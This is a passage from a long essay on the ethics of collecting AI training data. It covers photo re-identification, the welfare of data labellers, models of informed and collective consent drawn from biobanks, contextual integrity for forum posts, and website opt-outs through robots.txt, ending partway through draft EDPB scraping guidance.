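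Those clues can be enough to identify someone. In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh, Benenson and colleagues trained software on photographs from Flickr, with an average of about ten labelled pictures of each person. They then blacked out everyone's head. When the new pictures came from the same event as the labelled ones, the software named the right person 80.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% when heads were visible. When the pictures came from different days, it was right 14.7% of the time, compared with 47.4% when heads were visible. Always guessing the most common person would have been right 1% of the time in the same-event test and 4.7% in the different-day test.

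The software chose among people it already had pictures of, so the experiment does not show that anyone can name a stranger from a blurred photograph. The danger comes from someone who has other pictures of the same person. If a guest at Marta's father's birthday party posted a labelled photograph of him, software could match his clothes and wheelchair to the blurred photograph in CommonPool.

Recent work treats anonymising people in images as an unsolved problem. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a privacy system for smart glasses, lists body shape, clothing, silhouette and movement as clues to identity that remain when software replaces a face. *ReGenHuman* (2026) adds tattoos and background to the list. It replaces the whole person with a generated one, because blanking out skin and clothing makes pictures much less useful for tasks such as recognising what someone is doing. Some earlier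 systems generate the new body from the original image, so they cannot guarantee anonymity.

Blurring may also miss the faces of some groups more often than others. Andrews and colleagues cite a study in which software for detecting pedestrians was more precise for people with lighter skin, and face detectors may have a similar bias. Detecting faces with software that maps their geometry may even break the biometric privacy law in Illinois.

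### The people who look at the material

People must label examples before a classifier can learn from them, and people often check its results. Many of these workers also moderate social media or rate chatbot answers, and most investigations cover these jobs together, so the evidence is seldom about dataset screening alone.

The work can mean hours of looking at disturbing images. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP (2025) that he had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and trace their outlines, and that "mental health support was not provided". Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and reports psychological, sexual and economic harm. For *'In the end, you feel blank'* (Stephens, 2026), the Guardian asked eight companies in India about their practices, and only two said they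 offered psychological support. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the newspaper that she had not yet seen evidence of moderators who escaped psychological harm.

Pay for data work varies widely. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for US roles in law, medicine and finance. The Dutch research organisation SOMO says that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division reported earning less than the legal minimum, with no health insurance or paid leave. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Kenyan workers as still underpaid. American data workers also report low wages, unpaid training and no mental health protections in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which is based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews.

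Workers who object have little recourse. In Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025), a Colombian moderator described having nightmares and being afraid to discuss them in therapy because of a non-disclosure agreement. SOMO reports that one platform Google used made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Some workers do not know which company to complain about. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes Kenyan labellers who did not know that their platform, Remotasks, belonged to Scale AI, a large supplier of training data.

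Some workers have challenged their employers anyway. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* reports that more than 100 former moderators in Kenya sued Meta and its contractor Sama, and that a Spanish court recognised a moderator's trauma as a work injury. In January 2026, workers in Dublin went on strike at Covalen, which provides AI training services to Meta. Kanyugi's union, the Data Labelers Association, has about 800 members.

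These sources cannot show what proportion of workers are harmed. Unions and campaigners produced several of them, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. But similar complaints come from several countries and employers, and the court ruling does not depend on a survey.

Fair treatment would start with telling workers what they will see and who the work is for, and letting them decline without losing other work. Pay should cover training and time spent waiting for tasks. Counselling should continue after a contract ends, because Stephens describes psychological effects that often appear later. Confidentiality clauses should not stop workers from speaking to a therapist, lawyer or labour inspector. Equidem wants the companies at the top of the supply chain to suspend gagging clauses and respect workers' right to organise. A curator who uses a contractor can write such terms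 into the contract and ask for proof, including the pay figures that one interviewee in Zhao and colleagues' study could not get.

### Is it better not to collect the material?

The case for filtering is strong once a curator has the data. Matching fingerprints takes little effort and prevents some of the gravest harm. Other filters reduce the amount of private or abusive material that reaches a dataset's users, who can be numerous. According to Hong and colleagues, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times by 2025. Fixing a dataset once is more efficient than fixing every model trained on it. Data collected with permission still needs checking, which is why people reviewed the pictures in FHIBE, a consent-based image dataset.

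But a filter finds only what its makers designed it to find. The four text filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested were built to detect hateful, toxic or sexual language, not private information. Researchers found in 2026 that training data can pass a content screen and still make a model unsafe. Hong and colleagues argued in 2024 that better classifiers alone will not solve the problem of child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent, because no classifier is guaranteed to remove them all.

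Leaving material out from the start avoids some of these errors and spares people from looking at it. It also has drawbacks, because choosing sources is itself a way of filtering. The developers of BERT, an early language model, trained it on Wikipedia and books, which leaves out most of what ordinary people write online. The curators of ROOTS, a dataset for the language model Bloom, chose sources more openly by asking groups of language researchers to help select websites. This approach still excludes people, but it lets those who know a language debate the choices before anyone collects the text.

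The better way to handle harmful material depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For offensive language, where context matters and some can be left in, curators can label passages instead of deleting them and let users decide which to exclude. They can also publish what they removed. C4's curators released only scripts for recreating their dataset, which cost thousands of dollars to run, so Dodge and colleagues published copies with and without the blocklist applied. For sources likely to contain abuse images or medical records, even a few missed items can do serious harm, so curators should avoid collecting from them unless they have a specific need and can check every item.

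A filter may not flag an ordinary family photograph like Marta's. Her father would object that nobody asked him, and filtering can't fix that lack of consent.

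## What would informed consent to AI training require?

Andrews and colleagues divide informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and treat the right to withdraw as part of voluntariness. Medical researchers developed these standards for single studies with known procedures and risks. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, so a curator seeking consent to train one cannot fully meet these standards. The curator can still ask for consent to a limited range of uses, but that consent is worth little unless somebody enforces the limits.

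### Testing each element

Curators can tell people who is collecting their data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. Almost all participants in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to be asked before anyone trained a model on their work. They also wanted to know whether a company would keep the work after they left.

Nobody can tell people everything a model trained on their data will do. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an actor who records her voice for audiobook software. The same model could later produce a political endorsement or financial advice in a voice like hers. Medical data already raises this problem, because developers are training models on brain recordings, some of which clinical researchers collected decades ago. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh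 and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. A volunteer in an old epilepsy study could not have agreed to this, because nobody could have told her about it.

Informed consent also depends on whether people understand what they are told. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, cite studies in which participants in medical research often could not recall its aims and risks. They argue that consent can never be fully informed and that people need the relevant information. For a face recognition dataset, people would presumably need to know that software might recognise them elsewhere, but not how a neural network works.

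Explaining to people what they are consenting to takes effort. The CHRIS study, which follows the health of people in the Italian province of South Tyrol, sends participants an illustrated brochure, shows them a nine-minute film and has an assistant answer their questions, according to *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study*. A curator who scrapes billions of pictures has no comparable contact with the people in them.

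Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse without losing something they need. An interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) felt that the only way to keep her data out of AI training was to "opt out of the community" where she had shared it. The paper calls people like her reluctant data contributors, who would withdraw their data if informed and given the choice. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) similarly argues that users of online platforms have no real bargaining power.

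Some companies ask users for consent to train AI on their data. *Your Health Data Could Help Train AI* (IBTimes UK, July 2026) reported that Samsung's health app was doing so for health data. Such consent is voluntary only if the app works just as well for people who decline.

People must also be able to change their minds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. But deleting a record from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Informed consent would therefore require telling people when withdrawal stops being fully effective. The right to withdraw is also of little use to people who do not know they are in a dataset. People can ask to be removed from FFHQ, a collection of faces assembled without consent, but Andrews and colleagues call this option "hollow"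 for that reason.

### What biobanks have learned

Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for research that nobody has planned yet, so they have faced much the same problem for years. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, compare several ways of asking donors for consent. The main ones are these:

| Type of consent | What the donor agrees to | What it gives up |
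|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study, described in advance | Easy reuse of the data |
| Broad | Many future studies within stated limits | Knowledge of each study and control over it |
| Tiered | The categories of research that the donor selects | Simplicity, and choices that the categories don't cover |
| Dynamic | Each study in turn, or settings the donor can change online | Low set-up costs, and donors without the necessary devices or skills |

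Specific consent gives donors the most control. But contacting all of them before every study is expensive, and people who receive many similar requests may start agreeing out of habit. Researchers call this consent fatigue. Dynamic consent makes the requests cheaper to send but can cause the same fatigue.

Broad consent is easily confused with blanket consent, which covers all future uses. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* explains that under broad consent an ethics committee checks that each use stays within the biobank's scope. Even so, donors may forget over the years that they agreed, or learn from the news that researchers used their samples for something they oppose.

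Tiered consent would let a donor allow only cancer research, an example from *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*. Biobanks would then have to store each person's choices with the data and make sure later researchers follow them. Someone would also have to choose the categories, which may not match what donors care about.

Bruns and Winkler argue that asking donors to approve every study is no more respectful than broad consent. Some donors want to support research in general, and requiring them to approve each study would override that wish. A biobank could instead tell donors about every study and let them withdraw if they object. This would give them the same knowledge without requiring constant decisions, although silence from someone who never opens the messages is weak evidence of agreement.

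People's choices also depend on how researchers present the options. In *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) studied 18,212 people in an Australian project that tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research. Only 23.5% answered any of them, and the rest gave broad consent on another page.

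Most of the three-quarters never opened the page with the questions, so this doesn't show that they preferred broad consent. A small number of participants used a different form that took everyone to that page. Among them, 75 of the 86 who completed the form alone and all 132 who completed it with staff answered at least one question.

Among everyone who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 33.7% would let companies do so. Those who answered may not represent those who didn't. Still, the difference in support for universities and companies matters for AI because companies build many of the leading models, and a single question about "future research" would not reveal it.

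Participants could change their answers later, but only 282 did. Most changes came within an hour of their first answers. Others came soon after people received their test results or heard that the website was about to close, which suggests a right to change one's mind does little without reminders.

A recent breach at UK Biobank shows why the limits need enforcing. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered health data from its 500,000 volunteers, without names or addresses. UK Biobank (2026) traced the data to research projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, researchers at the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It had forbidden researchers to download individual records but did not check the files they took out. It has closed its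 research platform until it can check them.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight has to continue after researchers get access. UK Biobank wrote to every participant so they could decide whether to stay, and reported in June that few had asked to leave. This may reflect trust, or many people may not have read the letter.

Biobanks can usually check each proposed study against what donors allowed, but a developer who trains one model on data given for different purposes can no longer apply each person's permissions separately. If one contributor allows only medical uses and another allows any use, the developer has to restrict the whole model to medicine or leave out the first contributor's data.

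### Children, vulnerable adults and payment

Young children and some adults with severe illness or disability cannot give informed consent alone. A curator needs both a guardian's consent and the person's own willing agreement, known as assent. If a guardian's consent were enough, guardians could treat another person's face or voice as their own property.

A guardian's consent also becomes less convincing as a child grows up. Marta's son might enjoy being in a dataset at six and hate it at sixteen. A curator who still holds his picture could ask him again when he is old enough to decide, though this would come too late for any model already trained on it.

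Andrews and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on people's circumstances. An adult who can normally decide for herself may find it hard to refuse her employer or her doctor. Curators can reduce the pressure by having someone with no authority over her make the request, and they can explain more to people who need it. A physical disability alone is no reason to involve a guardian, and Marta's father can decide for himself.

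Payment can also pressure people into consenting. Some people trying to reduce racial bias in datasets have approached homeless people of colour, according to Andrews and colleagues. Someone who needs money for food may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, so a payment that looks generous can make their consent less voluntary.

It is fairer to pay people well for their time, without offering more for more sensitive data, and to let them keep the money if they withdraw. If they were paid nothing, poor contributors would bear the same risk for no return. Recruiting people from a range of incomes would also stop the poorest from bearing most of the risk.

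### Why a photographer's licence is not the subject's consent

A Creative Commons licence deals only with copyright. When Marta put one on her birthday photograph, nobody explained anything to her father or asked him to agree. He may have been happy for her to take the picture and even to post it, but that is not consent for a company to train software on his face.

A data subject who has consented must also be able to withdraw that consent, whereas Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. Someone who obtained the picture under one can keep using it on those terms even if Marta changes her mind.

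Illinois requires companies to get consent from the person pictured before collecting a scan of their facial geometry, even from a public photograph. China requires a person's separate consent to process their biometric data. Andrews and colleagues cite both laws to criticise curators who rely on Creative Commons licences.

The licences also do not reliably protect photographers. In the face recognition dataset MegaFace, 69% of the pictures had licences that prohibited commercial use. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that, judging by citations to the dataset, companies obtained it anyway. This does not prove commercial use, but the curators had no ready way to prevent it. The paper also warns that even people who agree to be in a dataset have not necessarily agreed to everything that others might do with it.

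### Objections to relying on individual consent

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that better consent forms would not solve the problem, because a company cannot tell people in advance about uses it has not yet thought of. They were writing about companies that analyse customer records, but their argument applies at least as well to general-purpose models.

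Even known uses are hard to explain. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox": a notice simple enough to understand leaves out important details, while a complete one would confuse even experts. Many people read neither. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, blame long legal texts, constant requests and designs that trick people into agreeing. They add that a notice works only when there is a moment to show it, so it doesn't help with data a company has already collected or with passers-by in a photograph.

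Barocas and Nissenbaum's other objection would apply even if everyone read and understood a perfect notice. When some people disclose a fact about themselves, a company can learn which visible traits go with it and infer the same fact about people who never disclosed it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases by other customers to predict who was pregnant.

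A shop needs only some of its pregnant customers to disclose their pregnancies before it can infer that others are probably pregnant too. Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant. From those who have said so, the shop learns that 60% of pregnant customers buy a certain lotion, compared with 10% of other customers, and it finds the same pattern for two more products. If purchases of the three products are independent within each group, then out of 100,000 customers, about 432 pregnant ones and 98 others will buy all three. A customer who buys all three therefore has about an 82% chance of being pregnant, and she could not have prevented the shop from inferring this by keeping quiet about her pregnancy.

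This is a powerful objection to treating consent as protection against inference, but a weaker one to treating it as protection against other harms. If Marta's father keeps his photograph out of a dataset, nobody can copy it from there and no model can memorise it from there, whatever other people agree to.

### Consent as a last defence, and consent within limits

One argument for consent is that it gives people a last line of defence against misuse of their information. Andrews and colleagues report this view and add that curators who never ask for consent may not fully understand how their data could hurt people. Someone can refuse to help train face recognition without knowing every future use of it. But consent doesn't protect people who click "agree" without reading, and it offers little protection against inferences from other people's data.

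A better reply is to accept that consent is not enough on its own. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they compare data collection with medical research, where a review board must decide that a study's value justifies its risks before any patient sees a consent form. The patient therefore chooses among options that other people have already checked. With online data, consent has often been the only check, so a click could permit almost anything.

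Wiertz and Boldt similarly argue that consent can be less specific where data is secure, anti-discrimination laws work and people have good reason to trust the institutions involved. They conclude that improving these conditions may do as much good as redesigning the consent form. The UK Biobank breach supports this, since a more detailed form would not have stopped anyone exporting the data.

Curators of training data could combine consent with limits. They could forbid uses such as identifying people or imitating a contributor's voice, and have independent reviewers approve each dataset user. The CHRIS study is a useful model. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* describes its consent as broad about the research but very specific about who may use the data and under what rules. Some conditions are compulsory, and people who still reject them after an explanation cannot take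 part.

Contracts can also set limits. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over the use of their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how well these agreements will protect actors.

Limits make a dataset less useful to some developers. A curator who has to approve each user cannot post the files for anyone to download, and a company building a general-purpose model may not accept restrictions on what the model does. A company that won't accept them is asking for blanket consent and should say so. Some adults may still agree, and Bruns and Winkler's point about overriding donors' wishes is a reason to let them. But Bruns and Winkler's defence of broad consent assumes limits and oversight, so it doesn't justify assuming that everyone else would agree.

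### Can a community consent?

Since one person's data can reveal facts about others, some researchers want groups to decide together how their data is used. Indigenous peoples have developed this idea in the CARE principles for Indigenous data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, data about a people should benefit them and be under their authority. Anyone who uses the data is responsible for showing how it supports that people, whose rights and well-being should come first.

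The organisation Local Contexts has created labels that communities can attach to recordings, objects and biological data. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels travel with the data and show later users what the community permits. A community could, for example, mark a recorded song as closed to commercial use. This helps only if people who copy the song keep the label and obey it. Anyone who scrapes a picture with its caption, as CommonPool's curators did, would lose a label displayed elsewhere on the page.

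A project with British choirs shows how collective consent to AI training can work, though it did not involve an Indigenous community. The Serpentine, a London gallery, worked with 15 choirs to build a dataset of singing for training AI. It appointed a data steward and drew up rules with legal advisers, and the choirs consented to training. The singers knew about the project and its purpose before training began, so it met several conditions that scraped datasets fail.

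But Perry and colleagues point out that the choirs' control did not extend to the resulting models. The choirs cannot decide who may adapt a model, on what terms people may share it or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for. A group that wants a lasting say would have to negotiate rights over the model as well as the recordings.

Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" for larger populations. Organisers would select members at random, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, while making sure the group reflected the wider population. The members would hear from companies, regulators and campaigners, and then allow a use of data, refuse it or set conditions. A hundred people who spend several days on a question can understand it far better than millions who see a pop-up. But nobody has tested the idea for consent to data use, and companies would need a reason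 to obey the result.

### Who may speak for a group?

Some groups have recognised ways to make decisions. An Indigenous nation may have a council, and a choir can hold a vote. Wheelchair users as a whole and people who appear in photographs online have no comparable process. Andrews and colleagues suggest a steering board of representative participants to decide how others may use a dataset. This could work for people who joined knowingly, but it would leave out people who are affected by a model but aren't in its training data.

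A majority may also agree to something that hurts a few of its members. Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest that assemblies include people with different attitudes to privacy, and that marginalised groups sometimes make their own decisions. This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to define the groups, and members of the same group can disagree.

The safest rule is that a group's permission can add to individual consent but not replace it. A choir's vote then could not force a reluctant singer to take part, just as a parent's permission is not enough when a child is unwilling. It is harder to say whether a group should be able to stop a member who wants to contribute. A veto would restrict the member's freedom, but it may be justified when the data exposes everyone else in the group, as with a family's genes or a community's sacred songs.

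Official representatives are not always suitable. Most of the Uyghurs whom the face recognition study might endanger had no say in it. Asking the Chinese government to speak for them would not have helped, because critics feared surveillance by that same government.

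## Does publishing something online amount to permission to train on it?

Publishing something online lets other people read it, but it does not give them permission for every later use. Curators who scrape the web rarely seek informed consent, and their usual defence is that the material was already public. That defence is fairly good for a washing machine manual but weak for a message someone wrote to fellow patients. A website can be set up to refuse AI training, but that choice is usually made by whoever runs the site or supplies its software, rather than by the people who wrote the messages or appear in the photographs on it.

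### The argument that public material is free to learn from

People learn from what they read online without asking permission. A nurse who reads a hundred patients' accounts of a disease will understand it better, and those patients have no reason to complain. Copyright protects how someone expresses facts and ideas, but anyone can use the facts and ideas themselves. A defender of scraping can say that a model takes the same facts and ideas from those accounts as the nurse does.

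The benefits also reach far beyond the companies that scrape. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, cite an estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by 2025. Asking everyone for permission looks hopeless. A curator who spent one minute contacting the owner of each image in CommonPool would need more than 24,000 years, and many owners are anonymous or dead.

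The comparison with the nurse is weaker than it looks because she remembers the gist of what she read, while a curator keeps exact copies, passes them on to strangers and may help to build a model that can repeat them. The difficulty of asking people for permission doesn't show that they have agreed, just as being unable to find the owner of a parked car doesn't give a driver permission to borrow it. At most, the difficulty is a reason to look for another safeguard in place of consent.

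People also publish things by mistake, without meaning to let anyone use them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, reports that Common Crawl's December 2024 archive contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that people have a right to privacy even in public, because the norms of the setting where they shared information still apply. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness concern what people reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about her health but not her salary. Norms of distribution concern where the information may go next. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* gives the example that many people would not mind if their doctor shared their medical records with another doctor, but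 would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis explains how to apply the theory. An analyst describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the norms that govern the transfer. If the technology is new, the analyst looks for a similar, familiar setting and asks whether the flow would break the norms there. A flow that would break them is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, well enough.

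### A forum post about an illness

Suppose Marta's father has a muscle disease and writes about it under a nickname on a patient forum that anyone can read without logging in. He describes the side effects of a new drug, asks whether others have kept their jobs and mentions that Marta may have inherited the disease. A curator's crawler copies the post into a dataset, and a company trains a chatbot on that dataset.

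The argument for free learning is strongest for what he says about the drug, because future patients could benefit from knowing its side effects and he probably posted partly to help them. But a model can learn about side effects without his nickname, his employer or other details that could identify him. The argument does not apply to Marta, because she did not publish anything.

Under contextual integrity, this flow of information is suspect. The type of information is the same as before, but the recipients have changed from fellow patients to a software company and everyone who obtains its dataset. The nearest familiar setting is perhaps a support group that meets in a hospital, where a visitor who recorded a meeting and gave the recording to a company would break the group's norms even if the door had been open.

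Whether training on the forum's posts is still acceptable depends on what the model is for. A model that explains side effects to patients would serve the forum's purpose, while one that helps employers spot sick applicants would work against it. A general-purpose model might do both. Under the theory, a curator therefore has some reason to accept a restricted medical use with identifying details removed, but little reason to accept unrestricted training.

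A company could reply that the forum is more like the letters page of a newspaper, where anyone may read and discuss what people write. Contextual integrity doesn't determine which comparison is right. Diamantis cites several critics who think the theory is too ambiguous to give definite answers, and predicts that companies would exploit the ambiguity in court, where they have more money and experience than the individuals who sue them. This is a serious objection to making the theory a legal test, but it matters less to a curator who wants to act well, because the curator can ask forum members which comparison fits.

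People seem to judge data use in roughly the way the theory describes. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, review research which found that most people don't know that researchers use their public data. When they find out, their reaction depends on the type of data, the purpose and who is collecting it, so knowing that the data was public isn't enough to predict how they will react.

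### How a website can refuse AI training

The oldest method is a text file called robots.txt, which a site's owner places at a fixed address on the site. The file names crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and lists the parts of the site that each should stay out of. An asterisk stands for all crawlers. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips whatever it rules out. An owner can exclude GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and still admit Google's search crawler.

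Owners now have several other methods:

| Method | What the owner can express | Why a crawler would comply |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which pages | Its operator chooses to |
| Terms of service | Detailed conditions in ordinary language | Its operator fears a lawsuit |
| Content Signals | Whether others may use the content for search or AI training | Its operator chooses to |
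| Network blocking | Which crawlers may connect at all | The network refuses the connection |

The internet company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025. An owner who adds the line "ai-train=no" to robots.txt objects to training by anyone, without having to name each crawler and risk getting a name wrong. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found that 4.5% of the websites they studied excluded crawlers under names that the AI company Anthropic does not recognise, but not the crawler it uses. They also found sites whose terms forbade crawling but which had no robots.txt file.

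These signals can have legal weight in the European Union. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that EU copyright law lets anyone mine material they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations, though the rule protects rights holders rather than data subjects.

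### The spread of refusals

*Consent in Crisis* tracked how quickly websites restricted AI training. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, to follow changes in the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler supplied about 1% of the text in these datasets. By April 2024, they supplied 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted far more of the text, including about 45% of C4.

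These figures count a site as restricted even if it excludes only one company. Among C4's largest sources, sites that excluded OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, while those that excluded Meta supplied 4.1%. The restrictions therefore favoured developers whose crawlers were less well known.

Recent figures for the share of websites that exclude AI vary widely because researchers count different sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of popular sites exclude AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% exclude all crawlers. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, acknowledges that the second group shuts out AI by default rather than by intent. Lawenda examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites in these countries opted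 out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

Even Lawenda's opt-out rates are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, whose crawler respects robots.txt and so tends to miss sites that exclude it. In Slovakia, where the national registry publishes every domain, Lawenda checked this with a random sample and found an opt-out rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Studies that use Common Crawl to measure refusal therefore miss many of the sites that refuse.

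### Who makes the choice

Marta's father cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file. The forum's owner may never have looked at it, because companies that supply website software often write the file for their customers.

Lawenda compared the files with suppliers' standard templates to find out who had written each opt-out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from the template of one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. By default, Shoptet allows search and refuses AI training. The line that sets this default appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between captures in August and September 2026, which suggests that one software update opted out thousands of businesses. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%.

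Opt-outs that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of a supplier's sites. Where owners had to switch the opt-out on, at most 2.1% did. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", because the supplier chooses the setting and the owner usually keeps that setting. The figures are poor evidence of what owners want, since some shopkeepers may be glad of the protection while others may want chatbots to know about their products. They are equally poor evidence that owners on other platforms have agreed to training, because most of those owners have not made a choice.

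None of these methods lets a forum member refuse training on a single post. Usually the only way to refuse is not to post, which is a serious loss for someone who needs other patients' advice.

### Signals that CommonPool's curators did not follow

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for signs of refusal in CommonPool. They identified the 50 web domains that hosted the most images in the English-language part of its smallest version, and two people read each domain's terms of service. About 60% of the images from these domains came from hosts whose terms prohibited scraping, and a third from hosts that limited use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

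The 60% figure covers only the 50 domains, which hosted about 45% of the images in that version. The terms are also those of the company that stores the image file, which may be a storage service such as Amazon's rather than the website where the picture appeared. The website's terms matter most, but nobody can check them because CommonPool's curators left out the page addresses. Lee and colleagues want future curators to include the addresses.

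They also searched captions, text inside images and hidden file data for copyright information. They found it in 1.22 million English-language samples from a version one-hundredth the size of CommonPool, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. In nearly nine-tenths of these cases, it was in the hidden data, where someone looking at the picture would not see it. A copyright notice makes it hard for a curator to claim not to have known about the copyright, though it is not a refusal, since the owner may be happy to license the work.

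Photographers also mark their pictures with visible watermarks. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. Software could not find them reliably. One detector found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in the CommonPool sample, and most of the CommonPool images it flagged had no watermark. It often mistook other text for a watermark. LAION-5B's curators had published a watermark score for each image so that users could avoid watermarked pictures. At the usual cut-off, about two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark, and it missed about half of the watermarked images.

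CommonPool is released as a list of image addresses, which also weakens robots.txt. Of about 1.1 million images whose hosts had a usable robots.txt file, 538,431 came from hosts that block GPTBot completely. Someone who downloads those images with CommonPool's script does not use the name GPTBot, so a rule against GPTBot does not apply. Of the same 1.1 million images, 313,920 came from hosts that now block Common Crawl, the original source of the addresses. Lee and colleagues suspect that these hosts added the block after Common Crawl's visit, but CommonPool still directs new users to them.

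### Whether crawlers comply

The most recent compliance figures are for a different kind of crawler, the page fetcher, which may load a web page to help a chatbot answer a user's question. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that in TollBit's measurements for the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had told them to avoid. TollBit sells content licensing and bot monitoring, so it benefits from publishers' concern about scraping. Digiday reported an earlier TollBit figure of 30% of all AI scrapes for the last quarter of 2025. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that compliance improved.

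Some companies say that robots.txt may not apply to their fetchers, which retrieve pages at a user's request. OpenAI and Perplexity argue that a person, not a crawler, has asked for the page, and Google takes a similar view. Anthropic says that all its bots obey the file. The argument about user requests does not cover training crawlers, which collect pages without one.

Evidence on other crawlers is thinner. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found crawlers obeyed stricter instructions less often. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had excluded its crawler. TollBit's figures cover only bots it could identify, so they would not include crawlers that disguise themselves.

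Site owners are therefore turning to blocks that do not rely on crawler operators to comply voluntarily. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, for sites newly joining its network. However, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who excluded AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Some companies also use the same crawler for search and training, so a site that refuses training may disappear from search results.

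### The European Data Protection Board's draft rules

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on when scraping people's data for AI is lawful, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Consultation closed on 30 October, and Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), did not expect a final version before the end of the year, so the rules below could still change.

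The Board agrees with defenders of scraping that consent is probably unworkable, because developers have no direct relationship with most of the people whose data they collect, but it does not conclude that developers may scrape freely. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that, under the draft, neither posting something on an open page nor having no robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping for AI.

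Companies would instead rely mainly on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. A developer must meet three conditions:

1. It has a legitimate interest, such as building a conversational assistant.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest and could not reasonably manage with less.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

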